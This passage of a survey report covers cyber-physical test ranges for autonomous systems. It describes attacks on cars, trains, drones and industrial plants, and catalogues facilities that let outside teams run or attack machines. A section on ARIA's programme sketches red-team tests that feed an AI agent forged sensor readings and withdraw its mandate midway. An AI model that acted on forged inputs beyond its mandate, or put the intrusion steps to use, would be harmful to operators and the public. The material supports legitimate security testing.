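# Cyber-physical ranges for testing autonomous systems

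## What a cyber-physical range is

A cyber-physical range is a controlled facility that connects networked software to physical hardware so that people can attack a system, stress it and measure its behaviour before anyone depends on it outside the range. The system under test might be a car, a warehouse robot, a pump controller or an AI agent that sends commands to one of these. The operator is the organisation that runs the range and is responsible for its hardware, safety and records.

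A cyber-physical range is named after the systems it tests. One definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *cyber physical systems* covers any system "integrating computation with physical processes" whose behaviour depends on both parts. A car with automatic emergency braking is a common example. A radar measures the distance to the car ahead, and a program calculates the time left before a collision and applies the brakes if that time gets too short. As the car slows, the distance changes and the radar measures it again. Nobody can tell from the code alone whether this works, because wet tyres and worn brake pads also affect how quickly the car stops. Some cyber-physical systems stay in one place. Kim's *Cyber-Physical Test Ranges*, a poster abstract from Texas A&M, includes the process controls of chemical plants alongside drones and autonomous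 vehicles.

### Cyber ranges and proving grounds

Two older kinds of test site stand behind the cyber-physical range, and each covers half of the problem.

A cyber range is a network that people build to practise attacking and defending it. NIST's one-page guide, *Cyber Ranges*, defines them as "interactive, simulated representations of an organization's local network, system, tools, and applications", with a simulated internet around them that includes web pages and email. Students use them to learn, security staff to rehearse, and companies to test products without putting a working network at risk. NIST's glossary entry, *cyber range*, is narrower and covers only hands-on training in a web-based environment.

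NIST allows real hardware in a cyber range, but the example it gives is network equipment. The machines the network controls are often simulated in software. In *A Modular Cyber Range Platform for Smart Energy Systems* (2026), for instance, the attackers target a virtual version of the inverter that feeds a home's solar power to the grid. They crack the household's weak Wi-Fi password, find the inverter, and discover that it accepts commands in Modbus, a common industrial protocol. One command halts production, and the people playing the plant's engineers watch the power output fall to zero on a dashboard. This makes sense as a rehearsal for defenders, but the output falls because a programmer wrote the virtual inverter to behave that way. A real one might ignore the command or restart by itself a minute later, and the exercise would not reveal that.

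A proving ground is a physical site for testing machines away from the public. FAME's *Proving ground* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated transport, defines it as "a predetermined area, designed to test various functions for ADS-equipped vehicles", where ADS stands for automated driving system. Regulators rely on these sites. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) covers the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, which a UN forum on vehicle standards approved in June 2026. Manufacturers will have to supply evidence from simulation, proving grounds and the real world, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. The brakes, road and obstacles on a proving ground are all real, but an ordinary track test does not include a person trying to deceive the car.

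### Why a false message needs both

Trains in the United States carry a device on the last car that receives brake commands by radio. The only protection on these packets is a checksum, a number that catches transmission errors. Any sender can compute it, so a person with a software-defined radio can forge a brake command. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warns in *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025) that a forged command could stop a train suddenly or cause brake failure. CISA knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

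The whole fault shows up only when a forged command travels over a radio link to real brakes. On a cyber range, a red team (people or programs whose task is to make the system under test fail) could forge the command packet and show that the receiver accepts it, but could not show what a long, loaded train does when the brakes come on without warning. On a test track, engineers would send only genuine brake commands, and the train would stop as it should.

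Proper authentication would fix the train's problem, but it can't prove that a message is true. Connected cars broadcast their position and speed to each other, and a digital signature can prove only which car sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. In *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of false messages in a traffic simulation of 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 sent false messages and 150 others acted on what they received. In one encounter, a stationary car reported a speed of 46.19 metres per second, about 166 km/h. The software in the car behind accepted the report and requested a speed of 18 metres per second. That car pulled away from near standstill and hit the stationary one two seconds later.

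The same experiment shows why tests should not stop at the network, since a count of delivered messages is a poor guide to what vehicles do. In an hour of simulated traffic, an attack that flooded the roads with messages produced 234,637 transmissions and 65 collisions, compared with 66 collisions when there was no attack. False speed reports, with half as many transmissions, coincided with 105 collisions. Faked emergency-braking warnings rarely got through to the vehicles' controls. In the run devoted to attacks on safety applications, only five emergency-braking requests based on false messages became commands.

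Gaber and colleagues ran their experiment entirely in software, so it is also a poor guide to what real vehicles do. They used one traffic scenario with fixed random seeds, and they switched off the simulator's safe-following check whenever a message-driven command was active. A real car with a working radar might well override a command to accelerate into a stationary vehicle, but testing this requires a physical car.

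Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) got closer in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, which studied cars that pool their laser scans so that each can see around corners. A dishonest participant can insert points in the shape of a vehicle that isn't there. The team drove three Lincoln sedans through Mcity, a mock town for vehicle tests, recorded the laser, position and radio data, and emulated the attack on those recordings. Over five seconds, a phantom car appeared across the victim's path in 76% of frames, and Baidu's Apollo driving software stopped to give way to it. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, made the forgery harder to spot by slightly shifting the apparent positions of real objects. Their attack triggered dangerous behaviour, such as needless hard braking, in up to half of the scenarios, though they also tested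 it on datasets.

The Mcity recordings came from real streets and sensors, and the driving software was real, but the braking was not. To find out how hard the car pitches forward and whether the driver behind can stop, somebody has to send the false data to a moving vehicle on a closed road and record both the message and how the wheels respond. A cyber-physical range is for this kind of combined experiment. *Towards a Cyber-Physical Range* (2019) surveys testbeds in five application domains and proposes a reference architecture for what it calls the next generation of cyber ranges, on the grounds that security tests on live systems are inadvisable even where they are possible. Projects with much the same aim also use names such as "cyber-physical testbed" or "hybrid cyber range", and CAVS's *Understanding And Preparing For Cyber Threats To Uncrewed Vehicle Systems* describes one such hybrid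 effort at Mississippi State University.

### The working parts

A test passes through five parts of a range, roughly in this order: hardware and simulation, the network and the attacks on it, safety limits, access for outside teams, and measurement. *Design of Cyber-Physical Security Testbed for Multi-Stage Manufacturing System* describes a small testbed at the University of Georgia that has most of these parts. Coshatt, Li and colleagues built it after finding that most existing ranges and testbeds covered ordinary networks, and that those with machines often simulated them.

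The Georgia hardware consists of four 40-watt electric motors that have to turn at the same speed, like the rollers in a steel mill. Few operators can afford every machine that a test involves, so larger ranges simulate some of them. For example, a real brake controller can sit on a bench while a computer feeds it the wheel speeds of a simulated car in real time. Engineers call this hardware-in-the-loop.

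Coshatt and colleagues built the network by connecting four cheap single-board computers, which stand in for office machines, to the workstations that control the motors. Their attack enters through an unsecured Wi-Fi point, scans for other computers and guesses a password. From there it sends commands that speed up, slow down or stop a motor, before moving to the next machine and repeating the process.

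The team also learned why a range needs safety limits. By trial, they found that the motors could all change speed by at most about 40 radians per second in one step without a fault. They then deliberately drove the motors past their rated speed, and after repeated attempts one could no longer spin properly. A truck or an industrial robot is far more expensive to replace than a 40-watt motor, so larger ranges need emergency stops, barriers and often a safety filter, which is software between a controller and the motors that changes or blocks commands that would leave a safe region. Because the filter prevents the operator from seeing what a dangerous command would have done, the operator has to record the controller's original commands as well as the machine's behavior.

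Teams that don't own a range can test their system by traveling to the site, connecting remotely, or sending their software for the operator to run. A remote connection gives attackers another way in. A team that sends its software needs a way to check that the operator ran that software and not something else. Attestation, which is cryptographic evidence from a chip about which software is running on it, can partly address this.

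A cyber-physical range has to measure the machine and the network together. Coshatt and colleagues put current sensors on the motors' power cables and sent the readings to a database by a route that avoids the network under attack, so an intruder on the control workstations does not automatically control the evidence. A score computed from the motor current jumped soon after an attack began. They argue that some attacks can be detected only by comparing network and physical signals, although their prototype did not yet combine the two. The simulated study by Gaber and colleagues offers a useful model for keeping records. They store the speed a car reports separately from its true speed, and they give each transmission and its reception a shared identifier. They also log every decision and command in between, so a reader can trace a collision back to the message that preceded it.

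Even a complete record covers only what happened on the range. The Georgia team admits that its network carried so little ordinary traffic that an attack stood out more than it would have in a busy factory. Engineers use the term "reality gap" for this kind of difference between how a system behaves in a simulation or range and how it behaves in use.

### Two meanings of "trusted delegation"

In February 2026 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published version 2.0 of the thesis behind a new programme, *Scaling Trust* (2026). The programme will fund tools that let AI agents negotiate and make agreements for people, and an Arena of competitions that tests those tools under attack. For the Arena, ARIA wants a realistic simulation that anyone in the world can use and a dedicated physical environment "where agents can be tested via trusted delegation". ARIA then asks readers,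 "Are there existing cyber-physical ranges we should partner with?"

ARIA does not define "trusted delegation", and the thesis supports two readings. It describes the physical environment as a way to lower the barrier to entry, which suggests that a team with no robots hands its agent to somebody who has them. But the whole programme concerns agents that act as people's "faithful representatives", which is a different sort of delegation. Both readings raise questions that a range has to address, so this report gives each a working name that is not ARIA's.

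In delegated execution, the operator runs another team's system on the range's hardware or gives that team remote access to it. Suppose a university group in Lisbon writes a controller for a robot arm it can't afford. The group sends the controller to a range in Bristol, where the operator loads it onto a real arm and returns the logs the next day. The operator needs some assurance that unknown code won't wreck the arm, and the group needs some assurance that the logs are unaltered and come from its own controller running on the arm it asked for.

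Delegated control is authority over a machine or resource that a person or organisation, called the principal, has handed to an autonomous system within stated limits. The mandate is a written statement of the goal, the permitted actions, the limits, the duration and how the principal can withdraw control. For example, a farmer might let an AI agent run the irrigation pumps overnight. Under the mandate, the agent must keep the soil moist, use only pumps one to three, draw no more than 20 cubic metres of water, and stop at six in the morning or whenever the farmer sends a stop command. ARIA's nearest equivalent is the "security policy" that an agent elicits from its user and then has to respect, for example by not leaking the user's data.

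A test of the farmer's agent would look much like the false-message experiments. A red team forges readings that report bone-dry soil, and the range measures how much water flows. Whether the agent has kept its mandate depends on whether it stays within 20 cubic metres, not on whether it believed the forged readings or reasoned sensibly from them. The red team could also have the farmer withdraw the mandate halfway through the night and time how long the pumps keep running.

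A trusted delegation test depends on delegated execution, examines delegated control, or does both. If the company that makes the farmer's agent owns no pumps and sends the agent to a range, the test does both, and it can go wrong in two ways. The agent may exceed its mandate even if the operator runs and records the test perfectly. Or the agent may stay within its mandate, but the company cannot know whether the operator ran the right version.

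## Who operates the ranges and who can use them

A company that makes an irrigation agent for farmers, for example, has to find an operator that has pumps and lets outsiders use them. Universities are the best place to start, because several let outside researchers use real robots or cars, though few stage attacks on the systems they host. Ranges that stage attacks mostly serve military customers or project partners, and some are known mainly from a building plan or a single demonstration. A set of water and power testbeds in Singapore comes closest to offering both open access and attacks.

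### Universities

A public-private partnership under the University of Michigan runs Mcity, the mock town where Zhang and colleagues recorded their three Lincolns. The track has a bridge deck, an underpass, guardrails, crash barriers and a house front for testing deliveries, according to Michigan Engineering's *Mcity unveils digital twin making its physical AV testing facility available* (2024). The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid $5.1 million for the digital systems that let distant teams use the track, and Mcity opened remote access in October 2024.

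Michigan Engineering's *$5M to enable remote, next-generation autonomous vehicle testing at Mcity* (2022) described the remote testing service as being for US-based researchers, especially those without their own vehicles. In September 2026, Mcity's *Get Remote Access* still listed it as operational and open to academic and industry researchers nationwide. Mcity accepted proposals for free access until March 2025. Applicants now try its open-source tools, then contact the staff to discuss a project.

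In the first trial, planning software at Purdue University, about 250 miles away, chose the path of a real car on the track while a simulator surrounded the car with virtual traffic. Mcity called the delay on the link "on the edge of acceptable" but good enough to be useful.

A team from the University of Washington made a more unusual request, for direct control of the traffic lights. Mcity's engineers built a prototype from a cheap single-board computer and wired it to the signals. They also had to change the settings of the unit that monitors the lights for faults so that it would accept any combination of signals. This would be reckless at a public junction, but on a closed track with simulated traffic it gives an outside controller the complete authority over the lights that a test of delegated control needs.

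None of the five uses that Mcity describes involves a cyberattack. Its traffic simulator can produce collisions, and Mcity says it could make the virtual cars more hostile to a visiting vehicle. A red team wanting to forge radio messages would have to arrange that with the staff.

Georgia Tech's Robotarium is much smaller and easier to access. It opened in 2017 as a $2.5 million laboratory with money from the NSF and the Office of Naval Research, according to Georgia Tech's *New Robotics Lab Allows Anyone to Control the Machines* (2017). Georgia Tech's *Robotarium* describes a 12-by-14-foot arena where overhead cameras track up to 80 palm-sized robots, which return to wireless chargers on their own after an experiment. Users prototype code in a downloadable simulator and submit the script through a website. Access is free worldwide. By 2021, hundreds of people had submitted thousands of experiments,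 too many for staff to supervise by hand, so the operators automated both the experiments and the safety checks, according to Wilson, Glotfelter and colleagues (2021) in *The Robotarium*.

In one of those experiments, a University of Illinois team ran an algorithm that brings a group of robots together even when some are malicious or broken, according to *CPS TTP Option Synergy Safe and Secure Open Access Multi Robot Systems*. The Robotarium can therefore host tests of bad behaviour within a group, if visitors program that behaviour themselves. It is unconfirmed whether the Robotarium still accepts experiments in 2026. Northwestern University has a similar swarm of robots, each about 11 centimetres across, and accepts outside code through GitHub, according to Dornadula.

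Southern Methodist University (SMU) in Dallas set out to build a range specifically for attacking autonomous systems. In February 2023, SMU's *Cyber Autonomy Range* described a design with four parts. A mission simulator gives the visiting system a task, and a world simulator feeds it artificial terrain and signals so that it behaves as though it were outdoors. A third program attacks its sensors, software and hardware. The last part, which SMU calls orchestration, records the results and plans the next attack.

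The university planned to keep the dedicated computers disconnected from outside networks and to wipe them of malicious software and customer data. It also planned to restart each event from a known clean state so that it could repeat a test. This arrangement suits a company that can bring its machine to Dallas, but it rules out the remote access that Mcity and the Robotarium provide.

In early 2023, builders were still renovating the first room of SMU's range, which was to have a workbench for the system under test and workstations for six to eight people. Two racks in the university's data centre would allow two separate tests. SMU planned the vehicle bay and the hardware-in-the-loop laboratory for the third of four phases, and whether it built them is unconfirmed.

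In early published work from the range, *SMU-DDI Cyber Autonomy Range*, Young, Bigham and colleagues (2022) slightly altered images to fool an object-recognition program. The program labelled a mobile home, a fire truck and a freight truck as black swans, each with 100% confidence. After the team added a defence that removes noise from the image, the program identified only the fire truck correctly. The Deason Foundation paid for part of this research. The experiment involved no vehicle, so it demonstrates an attack the range could use but does not show the range in operation.

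Mississippi State University has the military vehicles that SMU lacked. CAVS runs the university's project on uncrewed ground vehicles with three US Army organisations and several companies. The project extends existing cyber-range software to cover robotic vehicles and their physical response to an attack. The researchers are evaluating several military self-driving systems, developing automated attackers, and studying how to detect an attack on a vehicle's sensors and warn the soldiers who depend on it. The project's listed outcomes include a catalogue of vehicle components and their known weaknesses. CAVS describes a research partnership and gives no rates or booking procedure, so an outside team would probably have to join as a partner.

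### The Singapore testbeds

iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, runs the most useful set of machines for a team that wants to be attacked. Its oldest testbed, SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), is a small working water plant that Singapore's defence ministry funded and the centre commissioned in 2015. As iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* explains, the plant cleans about 19 litres a minute in six stages, which include chemical dosing, fine filters and ultraviolet lamps. Industrial controllers of the kind that factories buy run the process. The plant recycles its water or sends it on to a second testbed, WaDi, which models water distribution.

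The centre also has EPIC, a testbed for electric power, another for connected household devices, and MariOT, which reproduces a ship's control systems. According to iTrust (2026), MariOT dates from March 2025, and researchers use it to demonstrate new attacks and check defences.

Researchers, governments and companies can book these testbeds. iTrust's *Rental and booking* lists the on-site price of SWaT as S$445 for a private company and S$377 for a university or government agency, before tax, though iTrust does not state what period this covers. The ship testbed costs about twice as much. Users can also book the two water testbeds and the power testbed remotely for a 20% surcharge, with at least two weeks' notice, according to iTrust's *Remote access*. They connect through an encrypted tunnel to the plant's own controllers and operator screens, but only during Singapore office hours, which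 start in the middle of the night in London.

The centre also invites outside teams to attack its systems in a yearly contest. iTrust's *CISS 2026* (2026) reports that 70 red teams signed up for the 2026 contest, which began with a 48-hour qualifying round in July. In the September finals, teams played pirates who had to break into a port's 5G network, disable the power plant that guards a medallion, then take over a ship's systems and hide its position. Each finalist got four hours of live access to a mixture of physical testbeds and software copies. HM SecLab's *CISS 2025 Finals ICS CTF* (2025) reports that the team, which won the previous year's contest, took part from abroad with access to the real systems in Singapore.

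Outsiders can run these plants as well as attack them, and running them matters more for a test of delegated control. iTrust gives researchers complete access to the control logic and lets them upload their own code to the SWaT controllers. In 2015, for example, an intern, Siddhant Shrivastava, developed and installed a checking program for one of the controllers. An AI agent running the plant would do far more than that program, but it would send its commands to the same controllers.

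iTrust simplified SWaT's digital twin, a software copy of the plant, after offering it to Locked Shields, a large cyber exercise that NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia runs. Aditya Mathur, iTrust's founding director, recalls that the exercise's lead engineer dismissed the twin as a toy. After Shrivastava and a colleague added a realistic operator screen, a NATO officer called the twin too complex. iTrust then removed the last three treatment stages, and NATO has used the simplified version since 2021.

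### Governments and defence

The US Department of Defense's network of ranges, the National Cyber Range Complex, provides cyber tests, training and mission rehearsals for the department's testers, trainers and weapons buyers, according to the Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range Complex*. The centre operates the complex with authorisation from the US intelligence community, according to Eglin Air Force Base's *Test Resource Management Center National Cyber Range Complex Eglin Site*. The complex is meant to improve American offensive capabilities as well as defences. A British university that wants to test an AI agent there is unlikely to get access.

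The site at Patuxent River in Maryland is the most closely connected to autonomous machines. It focuses on aircraft and their subsystems, and was the fourth of its kind after sites in Florida and South Carolina, ExecutiveGov reported. According to NAVAIR's *National Cyber Range Complex Patuxent River*, its staff help weapons programmes look for vulnerabilities in closed systems, and the network between the sites can connect them to equipment and people elsewhere.

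Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, is known for a 2007 test in which engineers wrecked a large diesel generator by opening and closing its circuit breakers out of step with the grid.

In August 2026 the US Army opened four domestic sites, including Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, to companies without a government contract. Each applicant gets an adviser to help with scheduling, but ExecutiveGov reports that a request doesn't guarantee a site or a date. The Army wants to cut the wait from 12 to 18 months to 30 days, according to Defense Daily. The sites are mainly for testing equipment outdoors, and a team that wants to test its software against cyberattacks would need to bring or arrange the attacks.

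Europe's newest government sites concentrate on drones. In August 2026 the German Aerospace Center (DLR) opened a drone security centre that uses a former airport at Cochstedt, and it plans to spend more than €10 million on further facilities. Military Aerospace's *DLR opens drone security center for UAS and counter-UAS testing* reports that start-ups, established manufacturers and government bodies can use the centre. Outside organisations were already using Cochstedt in 2025, when they made up about half of its more than 200 days of use.

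In June 2026, the UK's defence ministry opened a centre in Swindon that it describes as Europe's largest for drone testing and development (Singsit, 2026, *UK MoD opens Europe’s largest drone testing centre in Swindon*). It is the obvious British site for ARIA to ask about, though a defence ministry may not want to give access to anyone in the world with an agent.

### Space agencies and drone laboratories

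Belgium's Cyber Security Test and Evaluation Facility (CyTEF) is a range for staging attacks on drones. The Royal Military Academy led the project with five companies, including the drone maker Airobot, according to *CyTEF* by the European Space Agency (ESA). ESA funded it through its navigation programme. The project ran from 2020 to 2022, according to the Royal Military Academy's *CyTEF*. The team put the controlling server at ESA's site in Redu and the attack equipment at DronePort, a drone airfield in Sint-Truiden.

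According to CyTEF (2022), the equipment could attack a drone in three ways. A signal simulator and a portable device could imitate or jam navigation satellite signals. A separate transmitter attacked the radio link between the drone and its ground station, for example by recording a signal and replaying it. An ordinary computer carried out known Wi-Fi attacks, such as disconnecting the drone from its controller or setting up a fake network. The server at Redu launched the attacks and stored the reports.

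The team demonstrated the facility in April 2022 and ran 15 attack scenarios against three types of drone over the project. The attacks had some effect on all three types. Drones with dedicated radio protocols held up better than those on ordinary Wi-Fi, and receivers that use several satellite frequencies held up better than those with one, according to ESA's *NAVISP supports cybersecurity for aviation* (2022). The team fed the satellite and radio-link attacks through cables and sent only the Wi-Fi attacks through the air, so most of the evidence concerns the drones' electronics, not how they behave in flight when they lose their position.

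The cables were used partly for legal reasons. Belgium generally forbids jamming, but its telecoms regulator makes exceptions for places such as prisons and military land, and for tests limited in time and scope. Drone manufacturers had asked to jam their own products, and CyTEF replied that they should do so at agreed premises. A range of this kind would therefore offer customers legal cover as well as equipment.

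The partners hoped to certify drones, lease out the equipment and become a reference site for defence. ESA now marks the project as completed, and there is no sign of a running service in 2026. DronePort continues to work in a related field. With the company SkeyDrone, it has launched a centre where makers of drones and counter-drone systems can test their products against each other, according to UAS Vision's *SkeyDrone and DronePort Sint-Truiden Launch National Counter Drone Testing and Expertise Centre*.

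The Galician technology institute ITG operates a drone laboratory in a former weapons factory in A Coruña, Spain. It evaluates and certifies drone security, and its engineers fake satellite signals, jam radio links, intercept communications and modify a drone's built-in software, according to El Español's *Dentro del laboratorio gallego que hackea drones para probar su resistencia* (2026).

Anyone who needs to test a system against real jamming in the open air can go to Jammertest, which Norwegian authorities run for one week each September from a village on the Arctic island of Andøya. They launch hundreds of attacks on satellite navigation, which make simple receivers give positions out at sea and smart watches show the wrong time, according to ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway*. The 2025 event drew 360 participants from 120 organisations, who brought vehicles, drones, helicopters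 and ships, according to ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest*. ESA used the 2026 event to test an encrypted satellite signal designed to help receivers reject fakes. Jammertest can show whether a drone copes without satellite navigation, but it cannot test how the drone's software handles a forged command because the attacks target only navigation signals.

In November 2026 Estonia was developing a range for satellite cybersecurity, which it is offering to other countries and companies, according to Aviation Week's *Estonia Offers Satellite Cybersecurity Test Range*. Ukkusuri, Tan and colleagues at Purdue plan a physical testbed that would repeat simulated attacks on fleets of connected cars (*A Cybersecurity Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, 2026).

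### Companies and shared robot fleets

Robot companies have a different reason to open their machines, which is to find out which AI model controls a robot best. Simulators leave out too much of the real world to settle this. RoboChallenge, from the robotics company Dexmal and the AI platform Hugging Face, put ten robots of four types online in 2025. The types are two common research arms, a cheaper tabletop arm, and a pair of arms on a moving platform. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lists only two authors from outside Dexmal, which suggests that the company pays most of the cost.

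Users get up to 1,000 recorded demonstrations of each task, train their own model on them and request a test. When their turn comes, they control the robot over the internet from their own computers. The first benchmark has 30 tasks on or around a table. The best of the five models in the first report completed only 42.67% of its attempts, even though the tests include no attacks on the models. Because the operator does not know who will control the robots, the team wanted arms that are durable or cheap to replace, and that limit their own force or are too weak to hurt anyone easily.

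*RoboColosseum* (2026) is the closest of these projects to what ARIA has in mind, because its participants already include AI agents. It connects robot sites in several places and runs eight AI systems on them. Five are models that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, and three are agents that the sites reach through a programming interface. The robots include a Unitree G1 humanoid and single and paired arms. One track tests the systems without training them for the task, and the other allows some task training beforehand.

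*AutoLab* (2026) offers outside researchers a room for wireless-network experiments, with identities for ten mobile robots and six wireless access points. Visitors set the robots' starting positions, and the site checks each experiment before running it. The room is divided by a raised threshold high enough to affect the robots' small wheels, so the operators block ordinary movement commands from crossing it and provide special commands for that. An outside agent planning a route across the room would need to be given this information.

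### Which ranges could host an outside agent

The table lists the main facilities. The last column gives the latest evidence of activity, because a laboratory's website often stays online after the laboratory closes.

| Range | Operator and main funders | Machines | Attacks or failures | Can outsiders run an autonomous system there? | Latest evidence of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mcity | University of Michigan partnership; NSF | Cars, traffic lights, mock town | Dangerous virtual traffic | Yes, US researchers by agreement | September 2026 |
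| Robotarium | Georgia Tech; NSF, Office of Naval Research | Up to 80 small robots | Misbehaving robots that users program | Yes, free worldwide | 2021 |
| Cyber Autonomy Range | SMU; Deason Foundation in part | Workbench and computers; vehicle bay planned | Altered images; wider attacks planned | Planned | February 2023, under construction |
| Uncrewed vehicle project | Mississippi State; US Army partners | Military off-road vehicle, simulation | Attacks on sensors and networks | Probably partners only | Undated |
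| iTrust testbeds | Singapore University of Technology and Design; defence ministry (SWaT) | Water, power and ship systems | Break-ins that reach the controllers | Yes, with their own controller code, for a fee | September 2026 |
| National Cyber Range Complex | US Department of Defense | Networks, aircraft subsystems | Cyberattacks | US defence programmes | Undated |
| Drone security centre | DLR; German state | Former airport, drones, simulators | Drone intrusions and countermeasures | Yes, companies and public bodies | August 2026 |
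| CyTEF | Royal Military Academy, Belgium; ESA | Drones, signal generators | Jamming, false satellite signals, Wi-Fi attacks | No current service | 2022, project completed |
| Jammertest | Norwegian authorities | Participants' own vehicles and drones | Jamming and false satellite signals | Yes, one week a year | September 2026 |
| RoboChallenge | Dexmal, Hugging Face | Ten robots with arms | Ordinary task failures | Yes, over the internet | October 2025 |
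| RoboColosseum | Network of robot sites | Arms and a humanoid | Ordinary task failures | Already runs AI agents | November 2026 |

ARIA asked whether it should partner with any existing cyber-physical ranges, and iTrust is the strongest candidate. It takes foreign users, publishes its prices, lets visitors change the code that runs a physical plant, and has hosted remote attackers at ten events. In March 2026 it also launched a partnership with the UK's National Edge Artificial Intelligence Hub on the security of AI devices in industrial systems. iTrust lets visitors control a plant and, separately, lets them attack one, but it does not advertise a contest in which one team's agent runs the plant while another team attacks it. The farmer's agent could face much the same test there, with real water and forged sensor readings.

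SWaT's main drawback is that it is one plant. It can give a handful of finalists four hours each, but an Arena open to the whole world would need software copies for the early rounds, which iTrust's own contest uses. The plant's tanks and pumps are also of little use for testing agents that have to move around or handle objects.

Mcity would suit agents that drive cars or control junctions, if it agreed to admit teams from outside the United States and give a red team access to its radio links. For robot arms, RoboColosseum has already done the awkward work of connecting general-purpose AI agents to several kinds of hardware. ARIA would have to supply the attackers, and the site owners would have to accept attempts to make their robots misbehave.

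## How real hardware and simulation are joined in one test

Before letting an outside agent run a machine, an operator has to decide how much of the test will be real. The farmer's irrigation agent could control real pumps that water a simulated field, for example, and a real car can drive among simulated cars. Each real part can reveal faults that a simulation leaves out, but it costs money and can break. The four common arrangements, from cheapest to most expensive, are a complete simulation, a real controller connected to a simulated machine, a scale model, and a full-size machine among simulated objects. Most published examples involve cars.

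### Everything simulated

In a complete simulation, the only real part is the software under test. The simulator for a self-driving car generates the camera images, the driving software returns steering and throttle commands, and the simulator calculates where the car goes next. No vehicle can be damaged, and the operator can run many copies of the simulation at once.

Liu, Wang and colleagues used a simulated copy of Mcity to test Autoware, an open-source driving program, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). Autoware drove about 3,500 laps over 936 hours on cloud servers, among virtual cars that sometimes made dangerous moves. On a small roundabout, a virtual car edged towards Autoware's path. Autoware planned a new route, hit an unknown error and got stuck. The error occurred only when the two cars were in a particular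 relative position, so a fixed list of scenarios would probably have missed it. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the team reported it.

Simulated brakes, like the virtual inverter in the cyber range, behave only as programmed. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) lists sensor noise and actuator delays among the things simulators do not fully reproduce.

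Simulating a cyber-physical system often requires running several programs together, called co-simulation, because a program that models traffic well may not model computer networks. In *Integrated Simulation Testbed for Security and Resilience of CPS*, Neema, Potteiger and colleagues describe a testbed at Vanderbilt University that can combine the traffic simulator SUMO with the network simulator OMNeT++. The testbed coordinates them through the High-Level Architecture, an IEEE standard.

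The simulators need a common clock because they run at different speeds. Suppose the traffic simulator computes a minute of driving in one second, while the network simulator takes ten seconds to compute the same minute of messages. If both ran independently, a car could cross a junction before the network simulator delivered its stop message.

Under the High-Level Architecture, a simulator requests permission from a coordinating program before it moves its clock forward. If the traffic simulator requests to go from 10.0 to 10.1 seconds, the coordinator holds the request until the network simulator can no longer send a message dated earlier than 10.1. The coordinator then delivers the waiting messages in timestamp order and grants the request. The wait can last a millisecond or an hour without affecting the result, because simulated time stands still.

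### A real controller and a simulated plant

A hardware-in-the-loop test, like the earlier example of a brake controller on a bench, connects a real device to a simulated plant. The plant is the machine or process the device controls, such as a car. To test the farmer's equipment this way, an operator could wire a real pump controller to a computer that calculates water flow and soil moisture. The controller would receive a moisture reading, send a command to a simulated valve and receive a new reading.

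A real device can't pause while a simulator catches up. If the controller needs a reading every 10 milliseconds, the simulator has 10 milliseconds to calculate what happens in that time. A late reading affects the controller as a faulty sensor would, so the operator may blame the controller for a problem that the range caused.

*VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform at Tongji University in Shanghai that tests domain controllers, the on-board computers that make a car's driving decisions. The platform accepts controllers from several suppliers, including Nvidia and Huawei. It sends the controller the movements of nearby vehicles, and the controller chooses what its virtual car should do. The test shows how the software runs on the computer it will use in the car, and the team treats it as a step before real-vehicle tests. Because the controller receives the movements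 as data, the test can't show whether cameras would have detected the other vehicles. It also can't show whether the tyres would have held the road.

Hardware also helps when nobody has a good enough model of an attack. Neema and colleagues divided nine traffic-light controllers on a university campus between their simulation and a hardware-in-the-loop testbed. The simulated lights responded to wireless traffic sensors, so an attacker could falsify the number of waiting cars. The lights on the testbed followed a fixed timetable and ignored the sensors, but an attacker could disable them, for example by disrupting their power. Together, these attacks raised the average trip time from 284 to 512 seconds. All the traffic was simulated, so the accuracy of these times depends on how realistically the virtual drivers behaved at a broken light.

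### Scale models

A scale model adds real motion to a simulation at a fraction of the cost of a full-size car. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup at Boston University that uses small robots that steer like cars. Motion-capture cameras track each robot, and software moves its digital twin to the matching position in a driving simulator. The team turns off the twin's simulated physics so that it moves only when the robot does.

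Simulated cameras and laser scanners on the robot's virtual twin take readings of a detailed virtual city. The robot combines these readings with data from its own sensors to calculate its steering and speed. Purely virtual vehicles drive in the same city, so the team can test heavier traffic than the laboratory has room for.

Lambertenghi and colleagues used a similar small car to compare two ways of supplying camera images. In their vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the simulator generated the whole image. In their mixed-reality tests, it drew only the virtual obstacles, as seen from the real camera's position, on a transparent background. Software then laid this drawing over the real camera's image.

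For distance readings, the software kept the nearer of the real and virtual values at each pixel, so a virtual box would hide the wall behind it. It did not compare distances when combining the colour images, so a virtual box that should be behind a real one would appear in front. Even so, mixed reality reproduced the car's behaviour on the real track more closely than the other methods did.

Shrinking a car also changes its physics. *Multi-Source Human-in-the-Loop Digital Twin Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes 1:14 scale cars, about 21 centimetres long, that run on a table at Tsinghua University in Beijing. A full-size speed of 10 km/h becomes 0.2 metres per second on the table. Accelerations shrink by the same factor, so an emergency stop at 7 metres per second squared becomes 0.5. Gravity stays the same, so the small tyres grip in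 situations where real ones would skid. A table like this can test communication and coordination between cars, but it is a poor way to measure braking distance.

### Full-size machines among simulated objects

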